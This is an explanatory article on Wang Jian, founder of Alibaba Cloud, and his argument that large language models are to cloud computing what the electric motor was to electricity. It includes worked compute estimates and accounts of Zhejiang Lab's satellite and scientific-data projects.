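# Wang Jian on large language models as the next stage of cloud computing

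## Who is Wang Jian, and what does he mean by cloud computing?

Wang Jian (王坚, born 1962) is a Chinese computer scientist who founded Alibaba Cloud in 2009 and has directed Zhejiang Lab, a state-backed research institute in Hangzhou, since July 2023. Alibaba Cloud belongs to the e-commerce company Alibaba and sells cloud computing, which is computing capacity provided over a network as a shared service. Customers pay for what they use instead of buying servers. Since 2023 Wang has argued that large models (neural networks that learn from very large amounts of data and can then do many different tasks) give cloud computing the use it had lacked, as the electric motor did for electricity. His argument depends on his idea of cloud computing, which predates large models and covers more than renting out machines.

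### From psychology to Alibaba Cloud

Wang was a psychologist before he moved into computing. He received his doctorate from Hangzhou University in 1990, became a professor there in 1992 and headed the psychology department from 1994 to 1998. He first encountered artificial intelligence in 1985, when Herbert Simon, a Turing Award winner who had spent much of his career studying how people solve problems, came to Hangzhou to teach for a week. In *下一个十年，杭州技术创新的锚点是科学数据*, an interview for the newspaper *Zhejiang Daily* (丁, 祝 and 吕, 2026), Wang recalls that Simon said the next ten years would be the decade of AI, but that he waited ten years and nothing happened.

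In 1999 he joined Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory in Beijing, where he became executive vice president, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhejiang Appoints Alibaba Cloud's Founder as Director*. Alibaba hired him as chief architect in 2008. He set up Alibaba Cloud in September 2009, led it until 2013, and managed the development of Apsara, the software that makes a data center's machines work together as one large computer. From 2012 he was also chief technology officer of the whole Alibaba group. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

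### Computing as a utility

Wang explained his idea of the cloud in *The New Internet Economy*, an English-language interview with Xconomy in January 2014. When the interviewer asked how Alibaba Cloud would compete with Amazon and Microsoft, Wang answered that its real competitor was Walmart.

In this odd reply, Walmart stands for the traditional economy, which depends on mass manufacturing. Manufacturing in turn depends on electricity as a utility that any factory can connect to. Without it, Wang said, there would be no Walmart. If the internet economy is to be the economy of the future, he reasoned, it needs computing as a utility in the same way. "We are competing with electricity instead of with the other cloud computing services," he said. He doubted that "cloud computing" was the right name for such a utility, and had thought of calling the company General Computing, on the model of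 General Motors.

A utility in this sense differs from selling or renting servers, which on the electrical analogy is like selling or renting generators. Suppose a furniture retailer uses software to answer letters from its customers. If it buys servers, it has to buy enough for the busiest week of January, and most of them stand idle in June. If it rents servers by the month, it saves the purchase price, but it still has to guess how many it needs, pay for them whether or not letters arrive, and fit its software to those particular machines. With a utility, the retailer doesn't have to guess, because it draws more capacity when letters come in, draws less when they stop, and pays for what it used. The supplier can offer this because it serves thousands of customers whose busy weeks fall at different times.

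In 2014, Wang told Xconomy that computing is fundamentally the same everywhere, just as electricity in the United States and China differs only in voltage and the shape of the plug. Selling converters is a good business, he said, but "a waste of resources for the world." He described his job as giving all of Alibaba's businesses (the interviewer counted some 25 units) one general supply without different plugs. So for him, who owns the machines is secondary. Computing is a utility when a single supply serves every use, and a rented server doesn't qualify because it is still a particular machine with a particular plug.

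He added that suppliers should not expect to know how people will use what they supply. He said Alibaba had defined itself as a data company at a strategy meeting in 2008. By this he meant that it provides the platform and infrastructure, while other people, who are "smarter than us", find the uses. He also said that data gain value through exchange, as money does when it circulates.

The comparison with electricity starts to weaken here, because a factory gives its power company only a meter reading, while the furniture retailer gives its cloud supplier its customers' letters. When the interviewer raised privacy, Wang replied that it is always an issue, that people have long given some of it up for convenience, and that Alibaba had to protect its customers' privacy but that the value it brought them was "even more important". Customers might accept that trade for those reasons, but computing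 would still differ from electricity, which people can use without making such a trade.

Wang was not the first person to propose computing as a public service. The American computer scientist John McCarthy suggested in 1961 that computing might one day become a public utility like the telephone system, and Amazon was selling computing capacity by the hour in 2006, three years before Alibaba Cloud existed. China Daily's speaker biography, *Keynote Speech Speaker* (2025), nevertheless says Wang was first. Porchlight Books' author biography, *Jian Wang*, says more carefully that he "took the lead in proposing" the model. He has a stronger claim to credit for building such a service in China, on a system that Alibaba developed itself.

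### The statement of March 2023

Wang restated the idea in March 2023 during the Two Sessions, the annual meetings of China's legislature and of its national political advisory body, of which he was a member. Chen (2023), in *Computing Power Is Digital Era Pillar, Alibaba Cloud Founder Says*, reported for the financial news service Yicai that Wang considered computing power, or compute, the most important part of the digital era and cloud computing the best way to provide it.

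These claims are independent. One could agree that compute matters more than anything else and still think that many organizations should own theirs. A retailer whose letters arrived at the same rate all day and all year would gain little from sharing machines, because its own would never be idle. The case for the cloud is strongest where demand is small or hard to predict, and Wang was speaking about small and medium-sized firms. He wanted them to become the main force in innovation, thought a sound environment would help them more than funds, and compared digitalization with the electrification of a hundred years ago.

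Chen's report contains no direct quotations, so "most important" may be Wang's wording or a reporter's summary of something longer. The report also does not mention large models, although ChatGPT had been public for more than three months. The statement therefore belongs with the 2014 view that compute is the electricity of a new economy and the cloud is its grid.

### City Brain

By 2023 Wang had already tried the idea on a city. City Brain, which he started in Hangzhou in 2016, processed images from roadside cameras on cloud servers, according to 丁 and colleagues. The system worked out how many cars were on the roads, which the city had not known before, then monitored traffic and adjusted the signals accordingly. Their account is good evidence of how the system worked, but it doesn't show how much drivers benefited because it contains no travel times from before and after.

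The biography from Porchlight Books describes City Brain as a nonprofit initiative and a personal effort of Wang's, though Alibaba Cloud also marketed a product under the same name. Wang founded a private research institute, the Yunqi Academy of Engineering, to work on City Brain. In 2025 he produced a report on AI and cities for UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for towns and housing, in which he asked whether a tenth of the resources that cities use today could support their future development.

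### What a large model adds

City Brain processed pictures for one purpose, whereas a large language model, which is trained mainly on text, can draft, translate or summarize a letter.

Suppose the furniture retailer now rents such a model to answer its letters. A developer must first train the model by running an enormous quantity of text through a neural network and adjusting the network's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until it predicts text well. Training takes a great deal of compute, concentrated in weeks or months. Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens every time a letter comes in. One reply needs very little compute, but the letters keep coming, and a popular model may serve millions of such customers at once.

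A model reads and writes in tokens, units that are often only part of a word, and suppliers commonly price its use by the token. If a letter runs to 300 tokens and the reply to 200, then a thousand letters a day come to

1,000 × (300 + 200) = 500,000 tokens.

At an invented price of 10 yuan per million tokens, the retailer would pay 5 yuan a day. (Real suppliers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads.) Wang translates "tokenization", the step that turns raw data into tokens, into Chinese as 脱壳, "husking". He explained to 丁 and colleagues that a model cannot use data until it has been tokenized, just as people cannot eat rice until it has been husked.

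Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, usually without the training data, a practice called open weights. The retailer could instead download such a model, adapt it with a few thousand of its old letters and run it without paying the developer for each reply. This can free it from relying on the developer, but it will still need compute, whether from servers in its own building, a private cloud that serves it alone, or a public cloud shared with many other customers.

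The retailer that pays by the token is also closer to Wang's idea of computing as a utility than the one that rented servers. It is billed for tokens rather than machines, much as an electricity customer is billed for kilowatt-hours rather than generators.

### His interests, and his posts at Alibaba

Wang founded a company that sells cloud services, and it stands to sell more if people believe that the cloud is the best source of compute and that large models are what the cloud is for. Chen (2025), in *Alibaba Thins Partnership Ranks by a Third*, put Alibaba's planned spending on cloud and AI infrastructure at more than 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years, more than its total for the previous decade. In May 2026 the company announced, in Alibaba Group's *Alibaba's Cloud Revenue Growth Accelerates to 40% as AI Strategy Delivers*, that the strategy was paying off. Wang saw computing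 as a utility before this boom, so the boom cannot have persuaded him of it. But by his own account he started the cloud business on that belief, and he has always had a stake in the question.

He also runs Zhejiang Lab, which depends on the state. Yicai Global reported that the Zhejiang provincial government sponsors the laboratory, that Zhejiang University helps to organize it, and that it opened in 2017 and had 2,200 employees when Wang took over. Chen (2025), in *AI's Future Belongs to Young People, Alibaba Cloud's Founder Says*, names Alibaba as a third founder, so his interests in the company and the laboratory overlap. The laboratory is now building a large model on scientific data, which gives Wang an institutional reason to think such data important.

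It is less clear whether he still holds a post at Alibaba. Alibaba Group's *Fiscal Year 2022 Annual Report* (2022) lists him as chairman of the Technology Steering Committee and a member of the Alibaba Partnership, the group of senior managers that can nominate up to a simple majority of the board. Yicai still called him chairman of the technology committee in May 2025. But Alibaba Group's annual report for the year to March 2026 does not list him among the company's directors, executive officers or 18 partners.

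Yicai's May 2025 article is weak evidence on this point because it calls Wang a member of the Chinese Academy of Science, while China Daily, the *Zhejiang Daily* interview and Yicai's own earlier reports name the Academy of Engineering. In April 2026, Alibaba created a new group-level technology committee led by its chief executive, Eddie Wu, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Revamps AI Structure With New Tech Committee* (2026). This does not prove that the old committee is gone, but a biography that GEO, the Group on Earth Observations, published for a meeting in May 2026 gives Zhejiang Lab as Wang's current post and refers to his work at Alibaba Cloud in the past tense. It is safest to describe him as Alibaba Cloud's founder and a former Alibaba executive, with no confirmed position there since 2025.

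Chen does not name Wang among the nine partners who left in the year to March 2025, so Wang must have left in another year. He may still have a financial interest, because some retired partners become honorary partners, who lose their vote but still receive part of the dividends and rewards. Alibaba lists only current partners, so its list does not show whether Wang is an honorary partner.

### Which words are his

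Wang's book on computing and the internet, *Being Online*, appeared before ChatGPT, so his case about large models has to come from speeches, conference remarks and press interviews, many of them in Chinese. These sources vary a good deal as evidence. The Xconomy interview prints his answers at length and in his own English, and the *Zhejiang Daily* reporters quote him in whole sentences, while the March 2023 report only paraphrases him.

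Readers can also easily mistake the views of Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming) for Wang's. Wu, an Alibaba co-founder, has been its chief executive since September 2023. He gave the main keynotes from 2024 to 2026 at the Yunqi Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual event in Hangzhou, known in English as the Apsara Conference. On September 22, 2026, Wu told the audience there that machine thinking could one day exceed human thinking a thousandfold (Yicai Global, *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold*, 2026). The same day, the company announced new AI chips and plans for models of up to 10 trillion parameters (Alibaba Cloud, *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy*). Two days later, Wang spoke at a digital trade fair in Hangzhou, where he told *Zhejiang Daily* reporters that AI lets people live better on fewer natural resources and that its purpose is to extend human creativity.

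## Why does he call large models the next stage of cloud computing?

Wang compared large models to electric motors at the 2023 Yunqi Conference, which opened in Hangzhou on October 31. The organizers had reused their 2015 theme, "computing for the value beyond calculation", this time with AI in mind, according to *Top tech conference eyes AI models* (2023). Almost five months later, the industry newspaper China Electronics News, 中国电子报 (2024), summarized his remarks at the start of an interview with him. The summary is in the reporter's words, so it is a better guide to Wang's argument than to his phrasing.

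### The motor

Wang compares cloud computing to electricity and GPT, OpenAI's family of large language models, to the electric motor. He argues that models will therefore come to use most of the compute that clouds supply, and that new kinds of business that run on models will then appear.

The history of electricity gives the middle step some support. Thomas Edison's first power station in New York sold current for lamps in 1882, but electric motors did not supply most of the power in American factories until about 1920. Cloud computing also had paying customers before large models, for uses such as video streaming and online games, so it is a little misleading to say that it was waiting for a use. Wang predicts that large models will outgrow those earlier uses.

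The last step depends on other people's inventions, since a motor is no use to a household until somebody builds a washing machine around it. In a September 2024 speech, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *Founder of Alibaba Cloud on AI, AI+ and AI Infrastructure*, Wang described ChatGPT in much this way, with GPT as the foundation and chat as one application built on it. Two months earlier, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he had predicted that AI would create new giant companies and revive old ones, as reported in Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Cloud founder Wang Jian* (2024).

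Wang has also shown a Yunqi audience a list of the twenty greatest engineering achievements of the twentieth century. Electrification ranks first, and the other nineteen all benefited from it to some degree. The list is good evidence about electricity, but it includes only technologies that succeeded, so it cannot show that the next candidate for a utility will benefit other technologies as much.

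### A third wave, and five kinds of work

In the interview with 中国电子报, Wang called generative AI the "third wave" of cloud computing in China. The first came about ten years earlier with cloud-native companies, which build their business on the cloud from the start; he cited Netflix and the Chinese game developer miHoYo. In the second, traditional companies began to use the cloud, but this did not put China's cloud industry, already behind its foreign rivals, on the right track. He said AI now gives the industry one opportunity, and it will either catch up or fall further behind.

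To take that opportunity, he argued, China must develop compute, cloud computing and AI models together. GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculating for AI, are the bricks. The cloud organizes them into a service, and large models are a use for that service. Running a model requires compute, but whether it requires the cloud is debatable, since a company with enough money can buy its own GPUs and organize them itself. Wang's answer was that OpenAI needed Microsoft's cloud service, not a supply of circuit boards.

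He also complained that people use "large model" too loosely and distinguished five kinds of work. The furniture retailer from the previous section illustrates most of them.

1. Training a base model, on a cluster of some ten thousand chips. This takes the most compute and the most skill.
2. Adjusting a general model to one industry, such as the furniture trade.
3. Building an application model, which need not start from a general model at all. A developer might train one on delivery records to predict when a sofa will arrive.
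4. Applying a model, as the retailer does when it connects one to its inbox.
5. Turning a model into a service and getting it to users.

Wang considered it careless to describe the fourth kind of work as developing a large model, as people often do. The distinction also affects his forecast. The first two kinds needed the most compute when he spoke, but he thought applying models might need more than training them as users multiplied. If that became normal in a country, he said, "our industry will have taken shape".

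### From two graphics cards to infrastructure

Wang gave a second argument at the Inclusion Conference in Shanghai on September 5, 2024. It starts from a 2012 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, who trained a convolutional neural network to recognize what was in a photograph. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled pictures, using two consumer graphics cards. The network got about 15% of the test pictures wrong, compared with about 26% for the next best entry in that year's contest.

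None of these ingredients was new, and Wang pointed out that every internet café in China had the same cards. The achievement was combining data, a model and computing power. From this he concluded that human creativity matters more than computing power while an innovation is still taking shape.

Wang said that data, models and compute have each grown more than a thousandfold since 2012, and that growth on this scale changes the nature of a thing. He quoted a remark he credited to the inventor of the Pascal programming language, that a baby's speed multiplied by a thousand is a jet plane. His figure is right at least for models and compute. The 2012 network had about 60 million parameters, so a model with 70 billion is nearly 1,200 times as large, and a cluster of ten thousand chips has 5,000 times as many as Hinton's students used. Managing such quantities takes new mechanisms, which Wang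 calls AI infrastructure. He considers data, models and compute core parts of it, and thinks none of them has any value outside it.

This is a good argument that somebody must make ten thousand chips work as one computer, but a weaker one for a cloud that many customers share. A training run keeps its chips busy day and night, so its developer has little to gain from sharing them. Inference is better suited to sharing because questions come in bursts and from many customers at once. Wang's utility would fit the AI industry rather badly if training kept using most of the compute, so his case depends heavily on his forecast about inference.

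In the speech, he also offered as evidence a chart of six leading American AI startups and the companies backing them. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon's cloud business backed the second company on the chart. By Wang's count, the backers were the world's first, second, third, fifth and sixth largest cloud providers, and Alibaba Cloud was the fourth. He thought Microsoft's cloud had played a pivotal part in OpenAI's success, even though Microsoft had not invented the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models.

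The chart shows that AI startups needed cloud providers' machines or money. It is harder to tell which, because few other companies could invest $10 billion in a startup.

### Will inference overtake training?

Two standard estimates make it possible to test the forecast. Let N be the number of parameters in a model and D the number of tokens in its training data. Processing one token takes about 2N operations, because the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training also requires calculating how to adjust every parameter, which takes about another 4N operations per token. Training therefore takes about 6ND operations in total, while inference takes about 2N for each token.

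For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

Training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Inference: 2 × (70 × 10⁹) = 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token

Break-even: (6.3 × 10²⁴) ÷ (1.4 × 10¹¹) = 45 × 10¹² tokens

So inference overtakes training in total compute after 45 trillion tokens. The crossover is always at three times the number of training tokens, because the size of the model cancels out.

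At 500,000 tokens a day, the furniture retailer would need 90 million days for inference to overtake training. Sheng Lei, a deputy director of China's State Information Center, a government research body, said in July 2026 that the country's daily use had passed 140 trillion tokens, according to 赵 in *阿里云WAIC论坛*. If the model above served all of those tokens, inference would overtake training in less than eight hours.

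This is only an illustration, because no single model serves all of China. At 140 trillion tokens a day, inference on models of this size uses as much compute as three such training runs every day, so training would need more than 1,100 runs a year to keep pace. But many people use smaller models, and many of the largest models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If the average token needed a tenth of the compute, the figure would fall to about 110 runs a year. Developers also spend compute on experiments, failed runs and models much larger than this one, which together could add up to 110 runs' worth a year. Wang's forecast is probably right for a country that uses this many tokens, though the margin depends heavily on which models people choose.

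Models also create demand that these formulas leave out. At the forum where Sheng spoke, Alibaba Cloud's head of databases said agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, had created about 120,000 databases on one of its services in a few months. The service had gained about 40,000 in the previous five years. These figures come from the seller, and an agent may need a database for only a minute, but they suggest models can increase the use of ordinary cloud services as well as GPUs.

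Greater efficiency could reduce demand. *阿里云创始人王坚最新发声：不要跟AI较劲，它不会取代人* (陈, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Wang predicted AI's use of electricity would improve as lighting did between early bulbs and LEDs, and that a task might one day need only 10% of the tokens it needs now. If so, demand for inference will grow only if people give models more than ten times as many tasks, and his forecast of growing demand depends on that further assumption. People may well do this, as they used more lamps when light became cheap.

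### Who owns the machines, and who gains?

Even if large models do use most of the world's compute, that compute need not come from cloud providers. In March 2024, Wang used OpenAI as his example of a model cloud customer. In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan with SoftBank, Oracle and other partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centers for OpenAI's own use. Elon Musk's company xAI had already built its own data center in Memphis. Similarly, some aluminum smelters run their own power stations, because very large and steady users of electricity have the most to gain from generating it themselves. The biggest AI developers use compute in the same way.

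The retailer could still buy its tokens from a shared utility much like the one Wang imagined, but the model developer would own it and sell the tokens.

So far Alibaba has not suffered from this. At the 2023 conference its chairman, Joe Tsai, said that half of China's language-model companies used its cloud, according to *Alibaba’s cloud unit now serves 80% of Chinese tech companies* in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. By September 2025 its AI-related cloud income had grown at triple-digit rates for eight quarters in a row, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025*. At that rate, the income at least quadrupled in two years. This is evidence that models bring customers to the cloud, but without the starting figure it doesn't show that models use most of the cloud's compute.

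Models that run on the user's own phone or computer raise a different difficulty. An electric motor runs on the customer's premises with current sent from a power station, whereas a cloud model runs in the data center and sends the customer only its output. A retailer that downloads an open-weights model and runs it on its own computer buys nothing from the cloud, like a factory that powers its motors with its own generator.

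How much AI work can move out of the cloud depends largely on memory. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters needs 2 gigabytes, which a modern phone can hold. A model with 70 billion needs 35 gigabytes, and one with 10 trillion, the size Alibaba announced plans for in September 2026, would need 5,000 gigabytes. Simple tasks may therefore move out of the cloud, while the hardest ones continue to run there.

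Another objection is that cloud providers may not gain the most, even if models do for the cloud what motors did for electricity. Motor makers, factories and shops profited from electrification as well as power companies. Wang's own favorite success story, miHoYo, is a cloud customer rather than a provider. It had revenue of 27.34 billion yuan in 2022 and a net profit of 16.145 billion, according to 中国电子报. Alibaba Cloud, meanwhile, had just cut its list prices by more than 20% on average, which Wang attributed to lower costs.

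Wang's motor comparison gives no reason to expect large profits for cloud providers. He might not mind. The reporter had the impression that he worried less about selling the product than about whether a complete industry would develop around it.

### Eddie Wu's operating system

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gives the cloud provider a larger role. In his keynote at the 2025 Yunqi Conference, translated in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he called large models the next operating system, the "Super AI Cloud" the next computer, and tokens "the electricity of the future." He expected perhaps five or six such clouds to serve the whole world.

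Wang compares compute to electric current and a model to a motor that uses it, so anyone might build the model. Wu instead compares the model's output to the current, which makes whoever runs the model part of the power company. He also said that he wanted Alibaba's own models to become "the 'Android' of the AI era". An operating system is harder for its users to replace than a motor, because other people's software depends on it. In Wu's version of the analogy, a company that owns both the models and the cloud can hope to profit from both.

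Wu also expects models to move beyond the data center and run on every kind of device, working with the cloud. He described today's practice of calling a model over the network as a primitive stage, like the era when users at terminals shared one mainframe, and said it does not handle privacy, long-term memory or quick responses well. His forecast, which he made at the cloud company's own conference, fits poorly with the view that computing should come from a central supply.

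He nevertheless planned for enormous central demand. He expected Alibaba Cloud's data centers to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, or about 26% more each year. In the same speech, he said that token use was doubling every two to three months, or growing at least sixteenfold in a year. Both growth rates can continue for a while if chips and models become more efficient quickly enough, but not for long, so either token growth will slow sharply or the energy target is too low.

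### Computing in orbit

Wang has also extended his idea of infrastructure to space. Zhejiang Lab leads the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a planned network of about 1,000 satellites that run AI models in orbit. The first 12 were launched on May 14, 2025, according to 戴 (2026) in *活力中国调研行｜把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转*. The laboratory relies on companies, universities and other institutes to build and own the satellites. 丁 and colleagues reported that by September 2026 the network had 16 satellites and had tested 25 models.

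The case for putting models in orbit is that satellites collect far more data than they can send home. Because bandwidth is limited and ground stations are too few, less than a tenth of their useful data reaches the ground. Ordinarily, a satellite photographs a region and transmits the picture before anyone discovers that clouds covered it. A model on board can recognize the clouds, stop the task and schedule another attempt. 戴 reports that in a trial with gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes of radiation from distant space, processing in orbit cut the daily download from hundreds of megabytes to tens of kilobytes.

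Wang hopes to complete the full constellation by about 2032, and it should be able to perform 10¹⁸ operations a second. If it did nothing but run the 70-billion-parameter model at full speed, it would process about 0.6 trillion tokens a day, less than 0.5% of China's reported use in 2026, so it is no substitute for data centers on the ground. It also differs from a cloud because it takes the machines to the data instead of bringing customers' data to shared machines. In that respect it has more in common with Wu's models on every device than with a power station.

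The constellation shares with Wang's cloud the expectation that other people will find the uses. In July 2026 Wang said there was no hurry to specify what the constellation was for, because nobody could imagine washing machines or refrigerators when electricity was new. 汪 (2026), in *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网*, quotes him as adding that the chief value of infrastructure is the room it leaves for others to innovate. But Edison knew what his power station was for, and he sold light from the first day. By appealing to unforeseen uses, one could also defend any infrastructure project, including those that never turn out to be useful. The constellation's work on cloudy photographs and gamma-ray bursts is a better defense, because those uses, though modest, already exist.

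## What does he think holds AI back, and what does he call hype?

According to Wallstreetcn, Wang said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2024 that the AI industry was most short of good applications, which lagged behind models. He said models in turn lagged behind the available compute, and compute behind the available electricity. At the 2026 conference, he said that the next breakthrough depended on scientific data.

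Wang ranked compute low on the 2024 list, though a year earlier he had called it the most important part of the digital era. The two views are compatible, because a resource can be essential without being the scarcest. But Dai Qionghai, a fellow member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, had told the 2023 conference that compute was AI's biggest bottleneck, according to whb.cn (2023).

### The novelist's notebook

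Wang gave his reasons in the March 2024 interview with 中国电子报. He compared training a model to writing a novel, and China's compute to a notebook. One notebook is too small for a long novel, but the next arrives before the novelist fills the first. He accepted that China would be short of compute in the long run, but thought it had enough for the training it was then doing.

Wang's comparison depends on continued deliveries of advanced chips, which US export controls are meant to stop. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia then designed versions for China that exchanged data with each other more slowly, but a year later the United States restricted those too. Wang was speaking five months after this second restriction, which had made the supply of new chips much less certain.

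Wang was right for a while that slower chips were enough to train a good model. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them and released it in December 2024, when it was among the best open-weights models in the world. In July 2025 Wang told Bloomberg that computing power was not the barrier "at this moment", though perhaps it would be in the long term, as quoted in Fintech News Hong Kong's *Alibaba Cloud Founder* (2025).

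Alibaba and DeepSeek soon described limits on their compute. That November, Eddie Wu told investors that Alibaba could not install servers fast enough to meet customers' orders. In December, DeepSeek wrote in its technical report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote enormous compute to research, while serving customers used up most of his own team's compute.

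Export controls were not the only cause, because cloud companies outside China were also struggling to meet demand. But Lin's complaint shows a gap in the comparison, which covers writing the novel (training) but not its readers (inference). Wang himself expected inference to need more compute than training. Once it does, answering customers' questions takes up chips that the next training run also needs, and a country can have enough compute to train a good model but not enough to both serve it and train a better one.

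### Piling up material

Wang was also relaxed about China's difficulty in making the most advanced chips. He told 中国电子报 that progress in GPUs was still essentially a matter of piling up material, whatever the manufacturing process, so China could look for a more practical way to do it.

Huawei tried this in 2025 with CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its own chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it could do about 1.7 times as many calculations per second as Nvidia's comparable 72-chip system. It needed more than five times as many chips and nearly four times as much electricity. So Wang was right that more chips can make up for weaker ones. He also thought electricity was the resource the industry had most of. But this method uses up chips faster than any other resource, and the United States and its allies also restrict the machines China needs to make them.

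By September 2026 his old company, Alibaba, had a better chip of its own. *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (TechNode, 2026) put its computing performance at three times that of its predecessor, and *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (Wu, 2026) reported that Alibaba's chip subsidiary intended it for both training and inference. This gives some support to Wang's confidence that new notebooks would come, but how much depends on how many of the chips Alibaba can get made, which a performance figure doesn't show.

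In 2024 Wang was more troubled by how China used its existing servers. He estimated that only 20% to 30% of them ran as a real cloud service. If he was right, sharing servers better would free a good deal of capacity without new chips. But most ordinary servers are poorly suited to training large models, so this would help a retailer's website more than a company like DeepSeek.

### Understanding the problem

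In his September 2024 speech, translated by Geopolitechs, Wang gave two reasons, neither of them compute, why somebody might fail to make anything better than ChatGPT. They were technology and failing to identify the real problem in a field, and he considered the second the biggest constraint.

The furniture retailer can easily make this mistake. If it thinks its problem is slow replies, it will buy a model that replies faster. But if half the letters are about the same missing screw, it would do better to put the screw in the box, because a more powerful model would answer the letters more politely without reducing their number.

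Wang applied the same idea to whole companies. He said Google was both capable and lacking. It published the transformer in 2017 but did not turn it into anything with the social impact of ChatGPT, and all eight of the paper's authors left, though he had heard that one had come back. He thought OpenAI succeeded partly because of its odd structure, a commercial company inside a nonprofit. He told investors that they could not have funded such a company by traditional methods.

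This explains who moved first better than it explains how Google later caught up. After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive declared a "code red" inside his company. OpenAI had meanwhile turned its commercial arm into a more conventional corporation, partly to raise money more easily. Google's lab DeepMind also made AlphaFold, the protein-structure model that Wang often praises. Even if an unusual institution may help people see a new use for a technology, a conventional one with enough money and engineers can evidently catch up.

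His own laboratory has reorganized on similar principles. It used to have 32 research centers, each with its own projects, budget and staff, and could not easily assemble a team from several of them. *之江实验室的“二次创业”* (江, 2026) reports that it now has eight, plus four teams that draw people from all of them for large tasks. One of these teams put the first computing satellites into orbit 287 days after the project was approved. The laboratory's engineers say the old system could not have done this, which is plausible, though they are not neutral.

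In the July 2025 Bloomberg interview, Wang said that models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, were "already good enough" and that what was missing was people with the creativity to build applications for them. Investing.com's summary, *Alibaba Cloud founder sees creativity as next AI frontier* (2025), reports that he preferred this approach to building ever larger models. A year earlier Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, had likewise called a base model worthless without applications, according to TMTPOST's *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*.

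Wang spoke to Bloomberg while American companies were offering a few AI researchers pay packages of $100 million or more. He thought such offers unnecessary at an early stage of innovation, when you need "the right person, not really the expensive person" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI Boom Or Bust?*, 2025).

This opinion is convenient for Wang, who directs a laboratory that cannot afford the most expensive developers. Its head of personnel told 江 that top model developers earn 10 million yuan a year at large companies and that the laboratory could not outbid them. In March 2024 it began to train its own developers. Applicants to its "seed classes" needed only basic programming skills and some experience of using a large model, and each class spent between 45 days and six months building a particular model. The laboratory has run 35 classes for more than 1,600 people. One class, held with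 the research arm of the genetics company BGI, produced Genos, a model of the human genome with ten billion parameters. Genos is decent evidence that less expensive developers can build a specialized model, at least when they have mentors and a great deal of compute.

### Husking the data

At least for science, Wang soon dropped his claim that existing models were good enough. He had already counted data as a core part of AI infrastructure in 2024, but by 2026 he was arguing that today's models contained the wrong kind of data. That July he told the Shanghai conference that the next breakthrough lay in understanding scientific data (何, 2026, *让AI学会“探秘地球”*). *Alibaba Cloud founder* (Liang, 2026) reported this as something the next generation of base models would need.

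He made the case most fully in a speech in Beijing, which 赵广立 (2026) edited for the newspaper *China Science Daily*. Large language models, Wang said, are really "large text models". A model that is given a scientific paper receives the words but not the measurements behind them. In the earth sciences, he said, more than 70% of the key information is in raw signals such as seismic waves and spectra. That percentage seems hard to measure, but his point is sound, because a paper on an earthquake may include only one graph and three numbers from months of recordings.

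A model can't use those recordings until somebody turns them into tokens, the step that Wang calls husking. Suppose a seismometer takes 100 readings a second. In an hour it produces

100 × 3,600 = 360,000 numbers.

If a model reads the hour's numbers as text, at about three tokens each, the hour takes 1.08 million tokens. A tokenizer designed for seismic waves might instead learn to represent each second of shaking as one token, reducing the hour to 3,600 tokens. The sequence would be 300 times shorter, which would make a pattern lasting several minutes much easier for the model to find.

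The model then turns each token into a long list of numbers, which gives its position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Tokens that play similar roles end up near each other. Zhejiang Lab wants text, code and scientific data to share one such space. The word "earthquake" could then lie close to the seismic trace of a real earthquake, and a pattern in one science might lie near a similar pattern in another. Wang hopes this will let researchers treat science as a whole, because he thinks the boundaries between disciplines come from the limits of human understanding. He told 丁 and colleagues that X-ray and satellite images put data into a form people can see, which a machine doesn't need.

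The comparison with rice is imperfect, because everybody agrees which part of the rice is the husk, whereas scientists often don't know which part of a signal matters. In 1964 two American radio astronomers spent months trying to get rid of a faint hiss in their antenna, which turned out to be radiation left over from the early universe. A tokenizer that had learned to discard noise would have discarded it. Compressing an hour of readings 300-fold means leaving something out, and nobody can be sure in advance that the missing part doesn't matter.

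Wang himself says that preparing data is hard. He gives the example of AlphaFold, where he says preparing the protein data took six years between the first version and the second. DeepMind entered those versions in contests in 2018 and 2020, so the six years must include earlier or later work. AlphaFold could also draw on protein structures that biologists had been depositing in a public archive since 1971, an advantage few other projects will have. Much of the labor in that case went into producing the data rather than preparing it.

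Other developers have chosen a different design. *Intern-S1* (2025), the technical report on a science model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a problem with using one tokenizer for all text. The same characters can mean different things depending on context. For example, "C" is a carbon atom in a chemical formula and a poor grade in a school report. A single tokenizer gives both the same token, and the common meaning can override the rare one. Intern-S1 therefore splits formulas and ordinary text by different rules and keeps their meanings separate by giving them orthogonal (right-angled) embedding spaces. According to the report, its compression ratio for chemical formulas is more than 70% better than that of other tokenizers.

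The two designs may be compatible, since a space with thousands of dimensions has room for many directions at right angles. But if the types of data start out separate in that space, the rest of the network has to learn the connections between them from examples, such as seismic recordings with written descriptions.

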